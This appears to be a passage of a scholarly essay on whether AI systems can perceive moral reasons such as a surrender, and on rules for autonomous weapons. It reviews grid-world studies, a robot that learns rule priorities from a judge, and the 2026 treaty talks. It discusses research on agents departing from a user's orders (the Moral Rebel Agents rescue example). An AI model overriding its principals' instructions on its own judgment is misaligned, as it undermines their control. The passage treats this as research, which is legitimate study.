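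They suggest writing down moral theories in a standard form, because many theories specify what is relevant. This resembles Herman's rules of moral salience and has the same limits, since a list will leave things out and a system can't use it to determine whether a half-raised hand counts as surrender. A more modest improvement would be to show people a scene without asking a moral question, have them write down whatever they would want to know before acting, and compare their notes with a model's description. This test would miss whatever those people missed, but the designers would no longer choose all the features themselves.

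Kierans and colleagues also distinguish two abilities a test might measure: predicting how people would judge a case, and deriving a verdict from the principles of a moral theory and the relevant features of the case. Neither ability guarantees the other. A model might correctly predict that most people would condemn shooting the wounded fighter, but justify that verdict by saying the harm to civilians would be disproportionate, when there may be no civilians nearby. MM-SCALE's acceptability ratings mostly test the first ability.

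A model's explanation is only a partial guide to which considerations it used. Kierans and colleagues warn that graders may reward a model for listing considerations that played no part in its conclusion, and may penalise one that used a consideration without stating it. A better check would be to remove a detail, such as a surrender, from the description and see whether the model's verdict changes.

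### A robot that learns reasons from a judge

A system can also openly rely on someone else to supply the features. Dargasz (2025) built one for a master's thesis at Saarland University, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. Her design implements a framework from *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), which uses the philosopher John Horty's logic of reasons.

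Her simulated robot has to carry a package across a river by a narrow bridge. The basic version of this world is a grid of seven by seven squares, with people walking about in it. If the robot collides with someone on the bridge, that person may fall into the water, and people in the water soon drown unless the robot pulls them out. Two facts matter morally, and each is the premise of a default rule, a rule that holds unless something overrides it:

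- B, "there is a person on the bridge", supports an obligation not to push anyone off.
- D, "there is a person in the water", supports an obligation to rescue that person.

A rule is triggered if its premise is true. It is binding if it is triggered, doesn't contradict the other rules the robot has accepted, and isn't defeated by a triggered rule of higher priority.

Suppose one person is on the bridge, right in front of the robot, and another is in the water beyond it, so B and D are both true. The robot checks whether any single move fits both obligations. The rescue requires it to step onto the bridge, but the obligation not to push forbids that step, so the robot records that it can't satisfy both. If it hasn't yet learned which obligation has priority, it picks one at random. If it picks the obligation not to push, a filter blocks the step onto the bridge, and the robot makes whichever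 other move is best for its delivery.

At this point a "moral judge" intervenes. In the experiments the judge was a simple program, though Dargasz would eventually like a person or a group to be the judge. The judge tells the robot that it should have attempted the rescue, and gives D as the reason. The robot then ranks the rescue rule above the other one. The next time it faces this conflict, it treats the rescue as binding and hands control to a neural network trained for rescues. It then goes straight across the bridge, even if it knocks the other person into the river. The robot starts with no rules and learns both through this kind of correction.

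That ranking is questionable, and Dargasz defends it only on the assumption that the judge can't tell how long the person in the water will survive or how likely a collision is to push someone in. In 1,000 trials, the robot always delivered the package, and it carried out a rescue in all 631 trials in which someone fell in. It also pushed people off the bridge 44 times, always when the two obligations conflicted.

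Dargasz compared the reason-based robot with an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with rewards for deliveries and rescues and a penalty for pushing. This agent pushed nobody and made a rescue in all 874 trials in which someone needed rescuing. It had learned that it had time to wait briefly for the person on the bridge to move on, whereas the reason-based robot's ranking made it rush. In another experiment, every trial began with the conflict, and the person in the water had a set chance of drowning at each step. When that chance was 30 per cent, the reason-based robot saved the person in only 413 of 1,000 trials and pushed someone into the water in 450. It kept to its ranking regardless of the risk because its reasoning does not take probabilities into account, which Dargasz acknowledges is a limitation.

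At each step, the robot starts reasoning only after a labelling function has read the true state of the grid and determined whether B and D hold. This labelling is easy in a simulation because the program already has the position of every person. On a real river, it would be the hard part, because the system would have to distinguish a drowning person from a swimmer, a dog or a floating coat.

The labels also limit what the robot can learn, because the judge can only give reasons that already have a label. If the person on the bridge couldn't swim, a human judge might consider that decisive, but without a label for that fact, the robot couldn't use it as a premise in any rule. Dargasz says her claims for the design rest on two assumptions, one of which is that propositions can capture everything morally relevant in a situation.

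Even with the right labels, the robot and the judge could apply the same obligation differently. For the judge, "don't push" meant staying off the bridge while someone was on it. The network for this obligation had been trained only with penalties for actual pushes, so the robot still walked onto an occupied bridge as long as it didn't push anyone off.

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, have since developed the design further. One module works out which types of action are permissible, another pursues the task, and a guard blocks whatever isn't allowed. Their main example is an AI therapist with only partial information about a patient, such as what he says and how he behaves. It would have to infer from this that he might harm himself before any rule about self-harm could help. The paper presents an architecture and leaves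 most of the empirical evaluation for later, so it doesn't show how reliably a system could make that inference.

### Acting under ranked norms

Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, test more systematically how agents act. They built 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which an agent must reach a goal while one or more trolleys threaten people, animals or robots. The designers of each test choose and rank the norms, and the agent gets a score between 0 and 1 for how well it respects the ranking.

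In one of these worlds, a trolley will kill five people if the agent does nothing. The agent can divert it onto a track where it will kill three, or push a bystander in front of it, which kills only the bystander. Suppose the top norm is to avoid harming anyone personally, as a push would, and the second is to minimise deaths. With the paper's example settings, the score is

(200 × adherence to the top norm + adherence to the second norm) ÷ 201

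Adherence to the norm about deaths is 1 minus the number of deaths divided by five. The scores for both possible rankings work out as follows:

| Choice | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Divert the trolley | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The same act can therefore get a nearly perfect score or a very low one, depending on how the norms are ranked. The large weight ensures that the top norm dominates, but it also means that, under the first ranking, saving two lives by diverting the trolley adds only 0.002 to the score. A high score shows that an agent followed the designers' priorities, but showing that those priorities are right requires a separate argument.

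The researchers tested agents trained by reinforcement learning, not vision-language models. An agent trained with a penalty for violating the norms did best in every scenario they reported, scoring 0.786 to 0.996. An agent trained only to reach its goal scored 0.037 in the standard trolley problem. But some high scores are easy to get. In one scenario where the agent could sacrifice itself, an agent that chose moves at random scored 0.955.

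In MoralityGym, Rosen and colleagues give their agents the position of everything in the grid and tell them whether each character is a human, an animal or a robot. The morally salient patterns are "designer-specified". MoralityGym can therefore show whether an agent acts on a ranking, but not whether it would overlook somebody.

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) considers when an agent should depart from its orders. In its example, a user sends a rescue vehicle to fetch John, but two other victims, Sheila and Max, also need help. An agent that maximises total points diverts to Sheila and misses John's deadline. A "dutiful" agent will also rescue others, but only if it can still reach John in time, so it collects John first and then Max. This is a sensible way to separate useful disobedience from distraction. But the program already represents the victims, their deadlines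 and the dangerous areas, whereas at My Lai, Hugh Thompson had to realise from the air what was happening before he could decide to intervene.

### From a good score to a reason

Suppose a future model mentioned the half-raised hand without being asked about morality, ranked the soldier's options as most people would, ignored the man's boots, and held its fire in simulations. This would be good evidence that it could detect and classify what matters morally, at least in scenes like those tested. Nobody has run any of these tests in combat, where there may be smoke and enemies have a motive to deceive the software.

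The answer "wrong" would be weaker evidence that the model took the surrender as a reason, since the model might only be repeating what people usually write about such cases. On Semler's account, the surrender would also have to control what the system does, and a test that ends with a verdict can't show this.

Good behaviour in a familiar setting can also mislead. In the first bridge world, Dargasz noticed that the reward-trained agent went to the place where a person was going to fall in and waited there, which looks like concern. In another world, an agent of the same kind made a rescue in all 877 trials in which someone fell in. When she moved it to a version with the danger in a different place, it made rescues in only 61 of 791 such trials. It had apparently learned what to do on one map, and someone drowning influenced its behaviour much less than the perfect record suggested.

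The reason-based robot does better by this standard. Its rescue network also needed retraining for the new map, but D triggers the obligation to rescue wherever the person is, and the judge can correct the rule's priority. That gives D some of the influence that a reason has on Scanlon's account. The influence is narrow, because D makes the robot attempt a rescue, but the robot doesn't watch the shore for people who might fall in. Jahn and colleagues call their approach to moral agency "as-if" and don't claim that their systems are moral agents.

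A critic who thinks that reasons require feelings won't accept any test score as proof. But researchers could design better tests for people who think what matters is whether a fact influences conduct. They could show a model the surrendering man during one task, then give it another that doesn't mention him, such as planning where a patrol should direct covering fire. If the model kept the fire away from his wall without a reminder, that would be better evidence than correctly answering whether shooting him is wrong.

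## What follows for the rules on autonomous weapons?

Suppose an autonomous weapon passed that test and every other, and wrongly shot far fewer people than soldiers do. Whether a treaty should let it attack people would depend on what was wrong with such weapons in the first place.

If the problem with autonomous weapons is that they misclassify people, the natural rule is a performance standard. An army would have to show that its weapon shoots surrendering men no more often than its soldiers do, or meet any stricter standard set by treaty. The tests would have to match the conditions of intended use, so the same weapon might be lawful in a mountain pass that only soldiers use and unlawful in a market town. The rule would allow more uses as the software improved.

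If the problem is that no machine can take a surrender as a reason, test results are irrelevant. In that case, nobody should let a machine choose which people to attack, in the pass or in the town, now or in the future. A ship's gun that fires at missiles could stay in service. The martial contract supports the same rule. Because enemy soldiers are the ones with the complaint, the rule applies even in a desert with no civilians nearby, where worries about reliability are weakest.

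Purves and colleagues stop short of a ban, since they accept that saving lives could outweigh their objection. Suppose an army expects an attack on a village to kill ten civilians with infantry and nine with autonomous weapons. A performance standard based on civilian deaths would let the army use the weapons. A ban would forbid them even if they were expected to kill only fighters. Purves and colleagues might reject the weapons at nine expected deaths and accept them at one, so a treaty would have to set the threshold or name someone to decide. Their view would probably support a presumption against the weapons that an army could rebut with very strong evidence.

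Someone who cares only about results might still want a flat ban. It is simpler to state than a performance standard, and armies have a motive to exaggerate how well their weapons do in tests. But she should be willing to lift the ban if there were good evidence that the weapons performed well, whereas someone who thinks machines can't make moral judgments should want to keep it even then.

### What the Red Cross, the campaigners and the United States want

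Governments have mostly discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. As Anews explains, the treaty's protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions to the draft. One would prohibit the development or use of autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships. This would rule out targets that are military objectives only because of how they are being used, such as a civilian bus carrying troops, which may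 be taking people to work by the time a weapon finds it. The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable.

The ICRC's reasons for the ban on targeting people are mostly about reliability and misuse. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering fighters. It adds that police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and that armed groups might acquire them. None of these concerns depends on what a machine can take as a reason. But in a joint appeal in August 2026, the heads of the UN and the Red Cross called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines "a moral red line" (reported in ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules*, 2026), which sounds much more like an objection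 in principle.

An organisation can consistently hold both views, and the difference would matter only if the weapons became very good. Software that recognised surrender better than soldiers do would resolve the worry about unlawful attacks on the battlefield. It would not affect the red line, and it might make misuse worse, since a government hunting down its opponents would also want a weapon that recognised people well.

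The proposed rule fits the argument from reliability better in another respect. It would allow an autonomous weapon to attack a crewed tank. If killing someone requires a moral judgment that no machine can make, the crew are owed that judgment as much as a man on foot. One of them might be waving a white cloth from the hatch to surrender. The tank differs in being easier to recognise and much less likely to turn out to be civilian. A supporter of the red line could accept the rule as a compromise, but her argument applies to crewed tanks and warships too.

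The Stop Killer Robots campaign wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the others. It often emphasizes responsibility. In a statement to the experts in March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued that meaningful responsibility and accountability require meaningful human control. Responsibility is a weaker requirement than moral perception, because an officer could answer for everything her weapon did without ever having seen the people it killed.

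US policy centres on human judgment but leaves open when anyone has to exercise it. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, quotes the Department of Defense's 2023 policy, under which commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Among other things, the weapon must be easy for trained operators to understand, give them clear feedback on its status, and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. How much judgment the policy requires depends on what counts as "appropriate". An officer might exercise judgment over the use of force when she decides to launch the weapon, and the wording doesn't require her to judge each target.

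### What the experts agreed

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarized the agreed elements at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that the elements, which are not binding, require control and human judgment to ensure that the use of autonomous weapons complies with the law of armed conflict. They also require that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

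Delegations understood "control and human judgment" in different ways. Italy said that people could exercise them directly or indirectly. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the words don't require "constant direct human control" and that a weapon may act on its own within limits a person has authorised. Panama regretted that the report lacked measures for applying human judgment and control in practice. A weapon that an officer launches and then ignores for several hours might satisfy the text on one reading and not on another.

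Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that several widely supported provisions disappeared because certain states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes. The final text doesn't mention ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch doesn't say which state asked for which deletion, but it is odd that the technical terms were deleted along with the reference to ethics. A government that rejects objections of principle to autonomous weapons, and thinks they could make war less harmful, would seem to have every reason to welcome a requirement that they be reliable. It might answer that existing law already requires this, or that each state should do its own testing. But without an agreed requirement, other states have little way to check whether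 the weapons do less harm.

The experts also had to define the weapons they were discussing. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon could still meet this description if a person had set the parameters of its targets. On the day the experts adopted the report, the chair distinguished between cases where the personnel responsible for an attack pick out a group of targets themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, and cases where they give the weapon a class of targets and leave it to find members of that class. In the second case, the chair explained, the weapon clearly counts as autonomous.

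This comes close to the philosophers' question about who decides. An officer who sends a weapon after six men she has watched by a fountain has decided about those men, while one who sends it after "armed men" has decided only about a class. Yet one of the six might surrender while the weapon was on its way, and her having picked him out would not help him. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", which seems a fair question about the text as a whole.

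### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do with the experts' work. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states begin negotiating rules. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of legally binding rules, as reported in its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

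Russia had said at the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions, because humanitarian law already applies in full and autonomous weapons could do less harm. It called human control important but said that each state should choose the form of that control. The United States praised the agreed text on control and human judgment, and wanted a multi-year mandate for experts to work out how existing law applies to the weapons. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate, and said that after ten years of discussion another mandate merely to deliberate would settle nothing. India wanted more deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. Switzerland preferred a binding treaty but would accept a mix of binding rules and political commitments.

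The conference closed early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument and will recommend its legal form in 2028. It could become a binding protocol, but nobody has promised that it will. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open. Anews reports that the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and urged governments to act on a resolution, backed by 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee in October, that called for negotiations.

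The new mandate is better suited to arguments based on existing humanitarian law than to arguments for new prohibitions. It covers how that law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it, along with "other possible measures". Julien Thoni, who presided over the conference, said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under that law and which they can only regulate. A weapon that can't tell a surrendering man from a fighting one raises an obvious problem under existing law. But the law already permits soldiers to kill the fighter in the doorway while he is shooting, so someone who thinks a machine wrongs him by killing him at that moment is asking for a new prohibition. Governments that see no need for new prohibitions can block it. A majority in the General Assembly could start negotiations instead, but the states most likely to use these weapons might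 not join the resulting treaty.

### The officer who never sees the target

At six in the morning, an officer gives a weapon a target profile for people carrying rifles and sends it to one street until noon. At half past nine, while the officer is asleep, the wounded fighter drops his rifle and half raises his hand. The officer has exercised judgment over this attack, but does her judgment make up for the weapon's lack of moral perception?

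Wood thinks she is in control of the weapon throughout. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Richard Moyes of Article 36, who in 2013 wanted it to cover "individual attacks". Wood objects that such a requirement would in effect ban any weapon that acts without supervision, including the anti-missile systems that hardly anyone opposes. Campaigners can avoid this by demanding control over individual attacks only when the targets are people, which is roughly what the Red Cross proposal achieves.

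Wood also argues against Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who in 2018 set two conditions for meaningful control. The system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the situation, and somebody with a proper moral understanding must be answerable for what it does. They argued that autonomous weapons fail the first condition, partly because the weapons can't adjust to the many morally relevant features of their surroundings. Wood answers that no law of war requires a weapon to respond to reasons, and that people control plenty of things that don't. He imagines a clever thermostat that keeps his office at whatever temperature feels right to him. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat turns the heating down, even though a colleague who falls ill in the cold is visiting. It has not responded to a moral reason to keep the room warm. But Wood argues that he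 still controls it, and that he is at fault if he forgot about his colleague.

Wood argues that a weapon can extend its user's will in the same way, provided she limits it sensibly. She can choose where and when it operates, what it carries and when it switches itself off. His example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises tanks by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer, so a careful officer would keep it away from building sites, and might use it in farmland only at night, when the tractors are in their sheds. Wood assumes that she acts in good faith and that the weapon doesn't go on learning after launch, since she would then no longer know what she had sent.

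This account convincingly explains control and why the officer should answer for the results, but it is less helpful on perception. In the thermostat example, the colleague sits in a cold room because nobody noticed that he mattered when the heating went down, and knowing whom to blame doesn't correct that failure. Similarly, if the weapon shoots the wounded man at half past nine, we can trace his death to the officer's decision at six. But she made that decision without seeing him and before he surrendered, and nobody perceived his surrender when it happened.

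The limits that protect farmers also do much less for a man who surrenders. An officer can keep a weapon away from tractors by choosing where and when to use it, but this doesn't work for people who surrender, because they are the same people she sent it to attack and they tend to surrender where the fighting is. She could exclude a place where she expected a mass surrender, but she would have no warning that one man was about to surrender.

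Wood's best reply is that the same is true of weapons most people accept. Nobody perceives a surrender in a trench while the shells are in the air, and an anti-tank mine may lie in the ground for months. He concludes that distance, in space or time, doesn't by itself undermine control, though it calls for more precautions. That seems right, but the length of the delay matters a great deal to the man being targeted. Suppose, for illustration, that in any ten minutes a fighter in that street has a 2 per cent chance of surrendering or being too badly hurt to fight. If the weapon strikes ten minutes after the officer sees him, her judgment that he may be attacked will be out of date about 2 per cent of the time. If it strikes after six hours and he is still there, her judgment will be out of date about half the time (1 − 0.98³⁶ ≈ 0.52). The real rate would depend on the battle, but even someone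 who accepts Wood's account of control should see this as a reason for strict time limits.

After six hours, the man's life depends on whether the weapon can recognise his surrender on its own. Its designers may have programmed it to spare people who surrender, but that helps him only if the software classifies a half-raised hand correctly. Wood would say that this is still human judgment, exercised in advance, and that an officer who doubts the software shouldn't send the weapon. Followers of McDowell would say that judgment exercised in advance is a code of rules, and that such codes miss cases like this man's.

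A person could instead watch through the weapon's camera and stop it if necessary. She might then see the hand and take it as a reason to stop the weapon, as long as she had a clear picture and enough time and didn't simply defer to the machine. If the weapon also had to hold its fire whenever the enemy jammed the link, the man would be safer, but the army couldn't use the weapon in many of the places where it most wanted one that could act alone.
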